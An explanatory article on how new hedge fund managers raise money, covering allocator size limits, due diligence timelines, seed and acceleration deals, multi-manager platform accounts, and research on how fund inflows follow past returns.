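An allocator that invests at least $50m and will hold no more than 10% of a fund cannot invest until the fund reaches $500m. If the allocator counts its own money toward that total, other investors must supply the first $450m.

| Minimum investment | 10% ceiling | 20% ceiling | 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $100m | $50m | $20m |
| $25m | $250m | $125m | $50m |
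| $50m | $500m | $250m | $100m |
| $100m | $1,000m | $500m | $200m |

Actual rules fit this pattern fairly well. In 2011 Boston wanted to invest at least $60m and required candidates to have at least $600m, a ratio of 10%. LACERS accepts strategies with as little as $50m and limits itself to 20% of a strategy, so it can invest at most $10m in the smallest eligible one. In private equity, it stays below 10% of a fund or $30m, whichever is lower, and won't join a fund in which any one investor supplies more than 30% of the commitments, which could rule out a manager who relies on one large backer.

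Good returns alone take a long time to make a small fund large enough for institutions. A $50m fund that gains 30% a year after fees, with no new money, needs almost nine years to reach $500m. Most managers therefore have to raise money from a series of investors, each helping the fund grow large enough for the next. AIMA's 2018 road map begins with the founder's own network and seed investors, then moves to wealthy individuals and family offices, then to funds of funds and private banks, and only later to pension funds and endowments. According to AIMA, more institutions become accessible once a fund reaches $100m. One billion-dollar manager said, "We didn't start speaking properly with Institutional Investors until year 3". In some cases it took until year 5.

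Pension funds can lower their minimum investment for emerging managers. MassPRIM's programme offered $10m to $50m per manager, and Texas TRS usually begins with $10m to $30m. By the end of 2024, Texas had backed 254 emerging managers since 2005 and had promoted 16 of them to its main portfolio, where it committed another $5.6bn, or $350m each on average. Only one of the 16 trades in public markets, and most of the others run private equity or real estate funds. *Section 8546* of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2020) keeps a manager in the state's emerging programme for three to five years before a possible move to the main fund. A pension fund may make a small first investment quickly, but it then puts the manager through its own trial period.

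### From a first meeting to a first investment

Managers in AIMA's 2026 survey took an average of 7.5 months to get from a first meeting with an investor to an allocation, compared with 6.3 months in 2022 and 8.0 in 2024. Firms with less than $100m took 7.1 months in 2026, probably because they deal more with family offices and other investors who invest small amounts. These averages cover only investors who eventually invested, and exclude the time spent getting the first meeting.

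Allocators find new managers mainly through people they know. In 2026, 40% named their personal network as their source, down from 65% in 2024, and 30% named a prime broker's capital introduction service, which arranges meetings between its hedge fund clients and investors. Most allocators in the 2018 survey attended only one to five capital introduction events a year. Public searches use an advertisement and a deadline instead of an introduction, which helps managers who lack connections but meet the minimums.

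**Meetings and investment research.** The allocator reads the record, then tries to learn where the returns came from. One investor in the 2018 survey wanted managers to explain their performance clearly enough to show whether it came from luck or a repeatable process. Another followed managers for some time before investing. A third said that a trader leaving a well-known hedge fund was "a different story" from one leaving a bank, since the bank's research and systems may have produced part of the record.

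Separate specialists often carry out operational due diligence, which covers who can move cash, who values the holdings and whether the administrator and auditor are reputable. Operational concerns were the barrier to investing that allocators named most often in AIMA's survey, at 86%, compared with 80% for an unrealistic target or a weak business plan. One investor who typically places about $10m wanted at least two people to run the fund and another two to handle operations, which would rule out a manager working alone, even one with excellent returns.

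LACERS publishes its full process for hiring public-markets managers. Staff advertise the search, a consultant ranks the proposals, and staff choose semi-finalists, whom the investment committee approves. Staff then carry out due diligence and pick finalists, the committee interviews them, and the board votes. If the committee and board each met once a month and handled one step per meeting, the approval, interviews and vote alone would take at least two months.

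Delegating approval to staff can shorten the decision. In Pennsylvania's programme, an internal committee reviews the manager, and the investment office can approve the hiring without a board vote unless the total allocation exceeds $100m. MassPRIM's *Investment Policy Statement* (2024) allows staff to choose emerging hedge fund managers within board-approved guidelines.

**Legal terms.** Lawyers then agree on fees, reporting, withdrawal rights and, for a managed account, what the manager may trade. The contract can require a young firm to buy things it does not yet have. Pennsylvania, for example, requires insurance against errors and employee dishonesty. For accounts of up to $50m, it generally caps the deductible at $50,000 or a tenth of the firm's retained earnings, whichever is greater.

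**Subscription date.** The money then waits for the fund's next monthly entry date.

A manager's track record may be old by the time it brings in money. In its 2024 search, Boston asked candidates for figures to June 30, or later if they had them, and set the deadline for October 28. A manager who relied on the June figures would have shown the board returns four months old when the evaluation began.

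MassPRIM's programme shows how long an institution can take when it also has to design the rules. Its board approved a search to begin building a portfolio of emerging hedge funds in December 2016, and approved the $500m programme on August 14, 2018, with the first three investments due in September. Cantrell (2018), in *MassPRIM Invests $150M in Emerging Hedge Funds*, reported on November 19 that the pension fund had chosen three funds for a total of $150m. That report came 23 months after the first vote but only three months after the programme's approval. Staff already had three candidates when the board approved the programme, so they had evidently examined the managers beforehand. An established programme with candidates in hand can therefore choose funds in a few months, while one that does not yet exist may need two years.

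### Approaching many allocators at once

A sensible manager talks to 20 potential investors in the same month. At a delay of 7.5 months per investor, approaching them one after another would take 12 and a half years.

A simple model gives an idea of the result. Suppose that no allocator can finish in under two months, and that after this each has the same chance of finishing in any given month, so that the average is still 7.5 months. The share that has invested after *t* months is then

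*share = 1 − exp(−(t − 2) ÷ 5.5)*

Suppose also that the 20 allocators will all say yes in the end and will bring $10m each.

| Months after the first meetings | Share invested | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | $33m |
| 6 | 52% | $103m |
| 12 | 84% | $168m |
| 18 | 95% | $189m |

The first cheque arrives after about 2.3 months on average, and half of the money arrives within six. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all 20 allocators agree. If only one in ten agrees, the manager needs 200 first meetings to win 20 clients, which would require a sales team. The model also treats the decisions as independent, but many pension funds rely on the same few consultants, so a single report could win or lose several clients at once.

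Investors can also get past the size limit by investing at the same time. An investor that can own at most 10% of a fund cannot put $50m into a $50m fund alone, but nine such investors can each put in $50m on the same day, because the fund then has $500m and each owns exactly 10%. If *N* investors each take the maximum share *c*, the fund grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *N* × *c*). With a 10% ceiling, one investor can enlarge the fund by only 11%, five can double it, and nine can multiply it by ten.

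This works only for allocators who measure their share after everyone has invested. LAFPP includes its own money in the calculation, but LACERS compares its investment with the strategy's assets "at time of hire", which probably leaves out money that others have only promised. All nine allocators must also be ready at the same time. In the model, the slowest of nine willing allocators takes almost 18 months, but if 27 are willing, the ninth is ready after about four months. Strong demand therefore speeds up fundraising more than proportionally, because the manager no longer has to wait for any particular investor.

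More often, allocators wait for others to invest first. Suppose a fund starts with $20m. Family offices are willing to invest at that size and will bring it to $100m. Funds of funds will add $400m only once the fund has $100m, and pension funds will add another $500m only once it has $500m. Each group takes 7.5 months to decide, and the example excludes investment gains.

| What the allocators do | Months to $100m | Months to $500m | Months to $1bn |
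|---|---|---|---|
| All start work at launch and invest a month after the fund is large enough | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Each group starts work only when the fund is large enough | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| All start work at launch, but pension funds also require a three-year record | 7.5 | 8.5 | 36 |
| Each group starts only when its conditions are met, including the three-year record for pension funds | 7.5 | 15 | 43.5 |

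The same investors with the same minimum sizes can thus take anywhere from under ten months to more than three and a half years. If family offices wanted six months of returns before a first meeting, every figure in the first two rows would rise by six months. The three-year record requirement adds more time than anything else in the example, but it delays only the pension funds, and the fund already has $500m by then.

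In the fastest case, allocators must spend months examining a fund that may never grow large enough for them. Few will do this for an ordinary manager, since the same work would let them examine a fund they could invest in today. They have more reason to do it if they expect the manager to reach capacity and turn later investors away. MassPRIM lists access to "future capacity" among the purposes of its programme for emerging hedge funds. Allocators who worry about being shut out may compete to invest early rather than wait for others. An unknown manager with only $20m has trouble creating that worry, unless one large investor is willing to ignore the size lock and put in seed money.

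## Seed deals, acceleration capital and platform accounts

A seed investor, or seeder, puts a large sum into a fund that has few or no other clients and agrees to leave it there for some years. In return, the manager gives the seeder a share of the firm's revenue. The seeder owns nearly all of a small fund and usually invests before the fund has any record of its own, both of which other allocators avoid.

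### The terms of a seed deal

In its annual *Seed Transaction Deal Points*, Seward & Kissel, a New York law firm that works on seed deals, reports how often the deals include particular terms. A few institutional seeders made most of the investments in the 2024 data, and nearly half of all the investments went to private equity, private credit and similar funds, so the percentages are only a rough guide to hedge fund deals.

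| Term | Share of 2024 deals |
|---|---|
| Lock-up of two years (funds that allow regular withdrawals) | 15% |
| Lock-up of three years | 55% |
| Lock-up of more than three years | 30% |
| Help with the new firm's running costs | 70% |
| Right to invest more later | 70% |
| Early release if a key person leaves | 96% |
| Early release after losses | 70% |
| Manager's right to buy the seeder out | 67% |

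Seed investments are usually large, and in 2025 they frequently exceeded $100m, according to Seward & Kissel's *2025 Edition of the New Manager Hedge Fund Study*. The investment firm Blackstone gave $250m to Covara Capital, which Sachin Gupta started in 2025 after the hedge fund where he worked had closed, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund start-ups face tougher fundraising as industry giants dominate*. Seeders rarely publish the share of revenue they take, but Opalesque's *Institutional seeders are driving up median check sizes* (2026), which covers the Seward & Kissel study, gives 20% as an example.

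The lock-up is the main thing the manager gets for that share. It gives the firm time to build a record and reassures other investors. If the seeder has locked up $100m and other investors have put in $50m, a rush to withdraw can take out at most a third of the fund. Lock-ups of two to three years were still the norm in 2025, according to Seward & Kissel. The study's lead author says in Hedge Fund Law Report's *Seed Deal Study Finds Maturing Market* that lock-ups and several other key terms have levelled off.

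Most seeders take their share from revenue, before the manager pays salaries and rent. If costs take up 60% of revenue, a 20% share takes half of what remains. The share usually extends to any new fund the manager opens. Many seeders also claim a share of any firm the manager starts within a set period after leaving, most often three years.

New firms have to hire before they earn much, so seeders increasingly help with running costs. The share of deals that included such help rose from 22% in 2014 to 76% in 2025. Seeders most often help by postponing their own share of the revenue, which leaves the manager more to spend in the early years.

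Capacity rights let the seeder invest more later, usually on the same favourable terms, even if the fund has closed to others. They can be worth more than the revenue share. In Seward & Kissel's example, a seeder earns $20m a year by putting another $100m into a strategy that returns 20%. A 20% revenue share would pay that much only if the firm's annual revenue reached $100m.

Seeders protect themselves with clauses that release them early from the lock-up. In about half of the 2024 deals that had a loss trigger, a loss of 15% or less was enough to end the lock-up, and only 11% of the triggers required a loss of more than 20%. Three-quarters measured the loss from the start of the investment, which gives the manager more room than measuring from the fund's peak. A fund that gains 40% and then falls 15% would hit a 15% trigger measured from the peak, even though it is still up 19% overall.

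The buyout lets the manager recover full ownership after some years. The price is usually a multiple of the seeder's average annual payments over the past one, two or three years. In 2024, three-quarters of these formulas used a multiple of five, and the rest used four. At a multiple of five, a seeder with a 20% share of revenue receives the equivalent of one year of the firm's revenue.

### When giving up a fifth of revenue pays

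A manager who gives up a share *r* of revenue keeps 1 − *r* of it. If fee rates are the same either way, the manager comes out ahead only if

*assets with the deal ÷ assets without it > 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

| Seeder's share of revenue | Extra assets needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 30% | 43% |

The seeder's money counts toward the extra assets for as long as it stays, so a seed deal can easily pay off for the manager in the early years. Covara had about $265m after a year, only $15m more than Blackstone put in. If Blackstone's share of revenue were 20%, the deal would still have paid off so far unless Gupta could have raised $212m without it. The deal would be harder to justify if Blackstone took its money out when the lock-up ended and nobody replaced it, because Covara would then be a very small fund that still owed a share of its revenue.

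Seeders often pay reduced fees on their own investment, which raises the threshold somewhat.

### A $100m seed, year by year

Suppose a manager has $10m from savings and friends and can either take a $100m seed in exchange for 20% of revenue or start without it. The strategy returns 10% a year after fees and can hold at most $1bn. Family offices will add $30m at the end of every year. Funds of funds will add another $60m in any year that the fund starts with at least $100m, and institutions another $150m in any year that it starts with at least $250m. The seeder withdraws all its money, by then $133m, when its three-year lock-up ends.

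| End of year | With the seed | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $110m | $10m |
| 1 | $211m | $41m |
| 2 | $322m | $75m |
| 3 | $461m | $113m |
| 4 | $747m | $214m |
| 5 | $1,000m | $325m |
| 6 | $1,000m | $598m |
| 7 | $1,000m | $898m |
| 8 | $1,000m | $1,000m |

With the seed, the fund passes $250m in its second year instead of its fifth. It also starts above the $94m that allocators in AIMA's 2026 survey required on average, a level it would otherwise pass in its third year.

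Some allocators would still hold back after the fund passed those sizes. The seeder owns 91% of the fund on the first day, 52% after a year and 38% after two. An allocator that refused to join any fund in which one investor held more than 30%, as the Los Angeles city pension fund does in private equity, would have to wait until the third year. The seed also doesn't shorten a three-year record requirement, though in this example institutions happen to first invest just as the third year ends.

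Revenue comes to about 4% of assets a year at the average fees Seward & Kissel found for equity funds launched in 2025 (1.69% of assets and about 19% of profit). Over the eight years, the manager with a seed keeps about $156m after paying the seeder, while the manager without one earns about $92m. From then on, both funds are the same size and the seeder's share costs $8m a year, so the $65m advantage would take another eight years to use up. Buying out the seeder at five times its annual payments would cost about $40m and still leave the manager ahead.

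All of this depends on attracting other investors. Covara started with more than twice as much seed money but attracted hardly any other investors in its first year.

The example also helps explain why seeders prefer strategies that can hold a lot of capital. In the first three years, the seeder earns $33m from the fund's returns and only $5m from its share of revenue. Once the fund reaches $1bn, the seeder collects $8m a year with no money at risk. If the strategy could hold only $100m, that income would be $0.8m a year. A manager with superb returns and little capacity is therefore probably a poor candidate for a seed deal, though a good one for an investor who wants only the returns.

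### Acceleration capital

An investor can also provide acceleration capital through a similar deal after the fund has begun trading. This investor takes less risk than a seeder because it can see real returns, a working office and audited accounts. According to Seward & Kissel, acceleration capital can persuade large allocators to reconsider a fund they already know.

The manager has more bargaining power too. Suppose no other money follows the investment. The largest share of revenue a manager could give up without losing income is then

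*largest share = new investment ÷ (existing assets + new investment)*

An extra $100m matters less to a larger fund. It makes up 67% of the fund's assets after the investment if the fund already has $50m, 50% if it has $100m and 20% if it has $400m.

In the earlier example, the manager without a seed has $113m after three years. Adding $100m of acceleration capital at that point would bring the fund to $213m a year sooner than it would otherwise get there. The same sum at launch saved three years, so the manager has good reason to offer a smaller share for acceleration capital. Seward & Kissel's figures do not separate acceleration deals from ordinary seeds, so we can't tell from them how large the discount is in practice.

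Small funds with good records can face heavy withdrawals in a crisis simply because their investors need cash, and a seeder can replace the money. Seward & Kissel expects such "stabilizing" investments to carry ordinary seed terms, even though the seeder is investing in an established business with a record. The manager has little bargaining power because the fund may otherwise have to sell holdings at low prices.

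### Accounts from multi-manager platforms

The fastest large allocations now come from multi-manager platforms, mainly the big multistrategy firms. Most of their trading teams are employees, but a platform can also open a separately managed account (SMA) with an outside firm. Because the platform is the account's only investor, the size of the manager's fund doesn't limit the allocation, and the platform doesn't have to wait for a subscription date.

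Goldman Sachs attributes the platforms' interest in outside managers to a shortage of talented people to hire. The money they place with these managers rose from $34bn to $47bn in the 12 months before October 2026, according to Goldman figures reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund hiring slows as multistrategy firms expand external allocations*. The average allocation rose 19% to nearly $190m, which implies roughly 250 allocations, about 35 more than a year earlier. Most platform money still stays inside the firms. The $34bn was about 8% of the $428bn that multistrategy firms had in total in 2025, according to deBoer-Jones in *Multi-Strategy Funds AUM Reaches New All-Time High Amid Solid 2025 Returns*.

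Platforms are a minority of SMA clients. Hedge fund SMAs held $255bn in total at the end of 2025, up 20% in a year, and Goldman puts this at 7.4% of the industry's assets (BNN Bloomberg, *Single-client hedge funds attract growing share of capital, Goldman report says*, 2026). That share implies an industry total of about $3.4tn. On HFR's larger total, it would be about 5%. Much of the SMA money is with old firms, and managers with more than $5bn had the largest increase in the number of accounts.

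Many new funds now depend on these accounts. According to Goldman figures in Hedgeweek's *Jain Global equities head exits to launch hedge fund*, about half of the hedge funds launched in 2025 began with SMA money, compared with 16% a decade earlier, and those that did got 84% of their initial assets from it on average. These figures are very unlikely to cover every launch, because HFR counted 561 that year, and half of that would exceed the number of outside allocations that all the platforms together appear to have. Goldman probably sees mostly the larger launches, and some of the accounts must come from pension funds and other clients.

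A platform account also reduces what the manager has to build. Ben Williams founded Bayhunt Capital in 2024 and runs $360m of real estate stocks by himself, all in separately managed accounts (SMAs), according to Business Insider's *Hedge funds are launching leaner and faster than ever*. An SMA client can check the cash and valuations itself, so it has less reason to turn down a manager who works alone. Outside firms handle the rest of the operations, and some managers start work within weeks of signing, according to Business Insider's *How one firm is helping emerging hedge funds launch*.

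A platform account can later help attract other investors. Andrew Komery left the hedge fund firm DE Shaw in early 2022 and founded Delta Global in 2023. Delta has invested only for Millennium, one of the largest platforms, and has returned 9.5% a year. Hedgeweek's *Millennium-backed Delta Global targets $1.5bn external fundraising* reports that it plans to raise up to $1.5bn from others in 2027 and already has commitments for about $1bn. Komery got a large account quickly, but money from other investors is not due until about four years after he founded the firm.

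Delta's regulatory assets of about $3bn are a gross figure. If the account holds $5 of positions for each $1 of capital, Millennium has put up only about $600m.

### The price of platform money

Platforms can withdraw capital as quickly as they provide it. In late 2026 Millennium took back more than $1bn from Troluce Capital Advisors and $500m from Axebrook Capital after both lost money, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium withdraws $1.5bn from external hedge funds following losses*. Both sums included borrowed money, and both firms expect to keep operating. A seeder with a three-year lock-up would probably have had to wait to withdraw, unless the losses were large enough to trigger an early release.

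A tight loss limit can end an account even if the manager is good. The next table gives the chance that a manager hits a 5% or 15% loss limit within three years, if volatility is 10% a year, the client measures losses from the start and cash earns nothing. The 15% limit is a common trigger in seed deals. The 5% limit is an assumption, because platforms' limits vary and are mostly private.

| True Sharpe ratio | 5% loss limit | 15% loss limit |
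|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | under 1% |

More than a third of managers with a respectable ratio of 1 would lose a platform account run on these terms, but only 4% would trigger the seeder's release. Managers can lower the risk by trading smaller positions, but this also reduces their profits. Managers with a ratio of 3 would rarely hit even the 5% limit.

Such loss limits also let a platform take chances on managers that other allocators can't. It doesn't need to be sure that a manager is skilled, because it can stop most of the unskilled ones after a small loss. It also sees the positions, often daily, so it can spot a manager who is selling insurance against a crash long before the crash comes. Close monitoring and the right to leave replace much of the evidence that another allocator would take three years to collect. The main remaining danger is a sudden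 loss that exceeds the limit before anyone can sell.

Transparency also exposes the manager to copying. A client who sees every trade can learn the strategy, and a platform has its own traders who could use it. Seed agreements often forbid the seeder to copy positions without paying fees. Managers with an unusual method have even more reason to ask a platform for the same promise.

*The Growth of Hedge Fund Managed Accounts* (2025), by Dechert, another law firm, concludes that separately managed accounts (SMAs) are good for managers on balance but warns about concentration. If one platform supplied $190m of a new firm's $226m, or 84%, its departure would leave the firm with $36m, well below the $57m that small managers told AIMA they needed to cover their costs.

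### Do seeded funds grow faster?

Seward & Kissel writes that seeded managers generally had "a considerable head start" and that the seed helped attract other investors. This is plausible, since an institution that has examined a manager and committed $100m has done some of the next investor's vetting. But the firm earns fees from these deals, and its study doesn't compare seeded funds with similar funds that had no seeder.

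According to Goldman, a hedge fund that starts with at least $1bn has an 84% chance of lasting five years, while one that starts with $25m has less than 50%. Part of the difference must come from the money itself, because a $25m fund struggles to pay its staff. But the founders of the largest funds also have strong reputations and long records, and they might have done better at any size.

Seeds can seem to help managers raise money even if they have no effect, because seeders choose good managers. Suppose 100 managers apply, and 20 have excellent credentials. Half of those 20 would reach $250m without a seed, but only a tenth of the other 80 would. The seeders pick ten, all from the 20. If the seeds have no effect, five of the ten seeded funds (50%) still reach $250m, compared with 13 of the other 90 (14%).

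The bias can also run the other way. Seeders may miss the best candidates, because a manager who can raise a billion dollars alone has little reason to sell a fifth of the revenue. A fair comparison would follow managers who nearly got a seed, but some of them never open a fund. Geoffrey Lauprete, the former chief investment officer of the quantitative firm WorldQuant, talked to Blackstone and Paloma Partners about backing a new firm, then dropped the plan and joined the hedge fund firm Point72.

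The evidence on returns is just as limited. Hedgeweek's *SMAs reach $255bn, Goldman says* reports that SMA clients earned about 0.4 percentage points more than comparable investors in the same managers' pooled funds, but notes that the accounts may not have caused the difference. Lower negotiated fees could explain a gap that small. The comparison also doesn't show whether managers who start with an SMA trade better than others.

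### Can an unknown manager get one?

Most of these managers had impressive jobs before they found backers. Komery was a managing director at DE Shaw, and Axebrook's founder came from York Capital. Townie Wells ran stock trading at Jain Global, which now invests only for Millennium, and is in talks with Millennium about a multibillion-dollar allocation. Wells discussed an allocation of similar size three years ago, so the platform has had time to watch the results.

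SMA clients seem increasingly willing to hire young firms. Seward & Kissel found that firms more than five years old ran only 27% of the SMAs in its latest survey, down from nearly 86% in 2024. A swing that large probably reflects a small sample as much as a change in the market. A Seward & Kissel partner described the newcomers as "high-pedigree", so the people running these young firms may already be well known.

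Some investors are trying to create a way for managers without such a past to raise capital. The Australian investor Alistair Fullerton plans to launch a vehicle called Track Capital in the first half of 2027. It would give new managers a managed account to build an independently verified record of up to 12 months, and those who did well could then receive more capital, according to *Mandalay Alpha Venture Fund to Back Hedge Fund Start-Ups* (2026).

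Allocator One, a fund of funds that specialises in new venture capital managers, invests in about 1% of those it reviews and typically commits $2m to $10m, according to *Allocator One Emerged From Stealth With More Than $100 Million* (2026). Hedge fund seeders invest much more in each manager, so they are probably at least as selective.

In theory, an unknown trader with an excellent record is a cheap bet for a platform. A $20m account with a 5% loss limit would put about $1m at risk, and the platform would also pay to vet the trader and monitor the positions. If the trader's true Sharpe ratio is 3, the account will probably stay within its loss limit, and the platform can add money in steps. The platform could instead hire the trader, which would give it the returns without helping to create an independent firm.

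An unknown manager can probably get a small account on the strength of an excellent record, but a $100m seed is much less likely. A seeder gives up the right to withdraw its money quickly, and its profit depends on the firm growing large enough for the seeder's share of revenue to be valuable, so it has to believe that other investors will want the manager too.

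## How strongly inflows follow returns, and at what size they stop helping

A seeder who counts on other investors to follow is relying on a pattern economists have measured many times. Good returns bring in new money, especially to young funds, but that money makes the fund larger, and a larger fund has more trouble earning the same returns.

### A model of investors who learn about skill

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, put both effects into one model. A manager's skill in the model is the average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, that the manager would earn on the first dollar invested, before fees and trading costs. Nobody knows how large it is, not even the manager. Investors begin with an estimate and revise it after each year's return:

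*new estimate = old estimate + surprise ÷ (K + t)*

The surprise is the year's return on actively invested money minus the old estimate. The fund's age in years, counting the year just ended, is *t*. *K* is the variance of one year's return divided by the variance of skill among managers, and the starting estimate counts as much as *K* years of returns. Berk and Green assume standard deviations of 20% for yearly returns and 6% for skill, so *K* is about 11. Investors therefore add a twelfth of the surprise to their estimate after a fund's first year and a twenty-first after its tenth.

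Trading costs per dollar rise as the fund grows. Investors add money as long as they expect the fund to beat the benchmark after costs and fees, and they take money out if they expect it to fall short. If the manager trades all the money actively, the flows stop when

*estimated skill = trading cost per dollar + fee*

A manager can also accept more money than the strategy can use and put the excess into the benchmark itself. Berk and Green show that total assets are then proportional to the square of estimated skill, so that

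*growth in assets = [1 + r ÷ (2 × f × (K + t))]² − 1*

Here *r* is the fund's return above the benchmark after all costs, and *f* is the yearly fee, set at 1.5%. Subtracting *r* leaves the growth from new money.

Suppose two $100m funds each beat a flat benchmark by 20%, one in its first year and the other in its tenth. Investors had estimated both managers' skill at 6.5%. For the young fund, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.20 ÷ (0.03 × 12.08), or 1.552, and its square is 2.41.

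| | Good year at age one | Good year at age ten |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate of skill | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Investment gain | $20m | $20m |
| New money | $121m | $53m |
| Assets at the end of the year | $241m | $173m |

The same return brings the young fund more than twice as much new money, because investors have less earlier evidence to weigh it against.

Steady returns make the difference much larger. If the standard deviation were 10% instead of 20%, *K* would be about 2.8. A first-year fund would then attract $245m by beating its benchmark by 10%, which is half the earlier margin but about as unusual. Investors learn more from a year of returns when those returns are steady, which is also why managers with a high Sharpe ratio can prove their skill sooner.

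Berk and Green's model explains why investors chase past winners even though most of those winners fail to keep beating the market. In the model, the winners are skilled on average, not just lucky, but investors give them so much money that their advantage disappears.

The model's fit to real data is weaker support than it looks, because Berk and Green chose the starting estimate of skill and its spread by eye to match the survival rates and inflows of actual mutual funds. Those choices imply that about 80% of managers can earn back their fees on at least the first dollar, which many economists would find generous. The model also assumes that money moves instantly, that funds have no minimum size, and that investors don't have to search for a manager. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles cases where investment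 returns themselves push a fund away from its best size. In Farnsworth's alternative, investors judge a manager against rival managers as well as against a benchmark.

### Investors in public funds chase the very best returns

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, followed 690 US stock funds from 1971 to 1990. They ranked each fund by its one-year return against funds with the same objective, then measured its net inflow over the next year as a share of its assets. Within the top fifth, a fund at the 90th percentile took in about 8.4 percentage points more than one at the 85th. Elsewhere in the ranking, a five-percentile difference came with at most 1.4 points more. Net inflows were barely lower for the worst funds than for mediocre ones.

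When Sirri and Tufano estimated the effect of each of the past three years separately, a high rank in the latest year affected inflows at least two and a half times as much as the same rank in either earlier year. Their data leave out funds that closed before 1987, but the pattern was the same from 1987 to 1990, when the data include closed funds.

*Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1995) examines how inflows to growth and growth-and-income funds varied with past returns from 1982 to 1992, using a method that let the data determine the shape of the curve. It also finds that managers changed the riskiness of their portfolios between September and December in ways that would tend to increase inflows, given that shape. Berk and Green compare the curve from their own model with Chevalier and Ellison's curve for two-year-old funds. The two curves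 have similar shapes, but real funds that only matched the market still attracted new money, which Berk and Green attribute to the growth of the mutual fund industry in those years.

The reward for top performance has probably shrunk since. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* updates this work and finds that the curve became less steep at the top after 2000. Managers who were behind also stopped taking extra risk late in the year, which makes sense if a lucky finish brought in less money than before.

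*Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) suggests that a fund's typical months matter more to inflows than its best ones. Inflows to ordinary funds respond to all parts of the recent record, but the response to the median result (0.080) is nearly twice the response to the best results (0.044). Investors in funds that mainly pay income react much more strongly to bad months. A manager with steady gains may therefore raise money more easily than one who earned the same total in a few very good months.

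Some investors buy after losses instead of chasing returns. *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (2026) compares ordinary exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, with leveraged ones, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply a market's daily moves. Money flows into the ordinary funds after gains, but into leveraged funds that bet on rising prices after losses. However, these investors are mostly trading on a market rather than judging a manager.

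Investors also have to hear about a fund before they can buy it. Sirri and Tufano found that funds grew faster when they got more press coverage or belonged to larger fund families. Flows responded most strongly to performance at funds with high fees, and they took high fees as a sign of heavier marketing. In *Marketing Mutual Funds* (2018), Roussanov, Ruan and Wei estimate that marketing affects a fund's size nearly as much as performance and fees do.

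### A fund's first rating at 36 months

Morningstar, a research company, rates mutual funds from one to five stars on past returns, adjusted for risk and costs. The top tenth get five stars. A fund gets its first rating at 36 months, so researchers can separate the effect of the public rating on inflows from the effect of the returns behind it.

Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) studied 3,388 US stock funds from November 1996 to October 1999. They predicted how much money each fund would have attracted without a rating, then compared this with what it did attract. Funds whose first rating was five stars were already attracting plenty of money before they were rated. After the rating, they took in an average of $26m more over six months than the predicted amount of about $49m, an increase of 53%.

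*Star Power* (Del Guercio and Tkac, 2008), a later version of the work, examined more than 10,000 rating changes. Money moved when the number of stars changed, and changes in underlying performance did not explain the movement. Some of the response came within the same month. Downgrades led to withdrawals, whereas Sirri and Tufano had found few withdrawals among the worst performers.

A change in Morningstar's method provided an even better test. Until June 2002, the company ranked all US stock funds against each other, so funds with the same style, such as investing in small or fast-growing companies, tended to rise and fall together in the ratings. It then began to rank funds only against others of the same style. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, found that before the change, the styles with the largest upgrades attracted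 more money over the next year than those with the largest downgrades, a gap of about 15% of assets. After the change, the gap vanished. Investors followed the ratings as closely as before, even though the same returns now earned different ratings.

Hedge funds have no single rating with this much influence. But if many allocators require at least a three-year track record, demand for a hedge fund could jump in a similar way when it reaches that age, even if nothing else about the fund has changed.

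### Pension funds hire winners, within limits

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the hiring decisions of 3,400 pension funds, endowments and similar institutions from 1994 to 2003. The institutions hired managers after large excess returns, which then mostly stopped. LeCompte reports in *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* that an earlier draft covered 8,204 hirings. Managers of US stocks beat their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% over the three years before being hired and 0.7% over the three years after. For managers of foreign stocks, the figures were 15.5% and 9.8%.

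A 12.0% total over three years is less than 4% a year. Pension funds evidently hire managers whose returns aren't spectacular, and a new manager whose returns are can't assume that the funds will invest proportionally more.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) measures how much good returns improve a manager's chance of being hired. It compares the winner of each of 5,245 US searches between 2002 and 2017 with the other managers the institution could have hired, who numbered about 90 on average in stock searches. A typical candidate had a 0.96% chance of winning. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of three-year returns raised that chance by 29%, to about 1.24%. A personal or professional connection to the institution raised it by 18%, and a strong connection by 69%. Connections helped small managers but had no detectable effect for large ones.

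The average stock mandate in these searches was $187m and the median was $40m. A manager eligible for 100 searches could expect to win about one, with or without the better returns. Across all 100 searches, the better returns would add an expected $52m at the average mandate size, but only $11m at the median. A single $40m account would still triple the assets of a firm that manages $20m.

The researchers included only managers with at least three years of returns, so their results don't cover how institutions treat shorter records. In the three years after institutions made their choices, the managers they hired earned a total of 0.93 percentage points less than those they passed over.

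### Hedge fund investors react quickly

The best estimates for hedge funds come from *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2013), which used yearly data on 2,687 funds from 1995 to 2010. An extra 10 percentage points of return in a year brought in new money over two years equal to 22% of a fund's assets, or 40% if the fund earned that return in its first year. Inflows responded less to returns at older funds and at funds in strategies with little capacity.

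About half of the growth came in the same year as the good return. In monthly and quarterly data, investors responded most to the month or quarter just ended, and the effect faded over two years. Money could arrive this quickly even though managers in AIMA's 2026 survey needed 7.5 months to turn a first meeting into an investment. Existing clients can add money much faster, and a good quarter may persuade an investor who has already spent months checking the manager.

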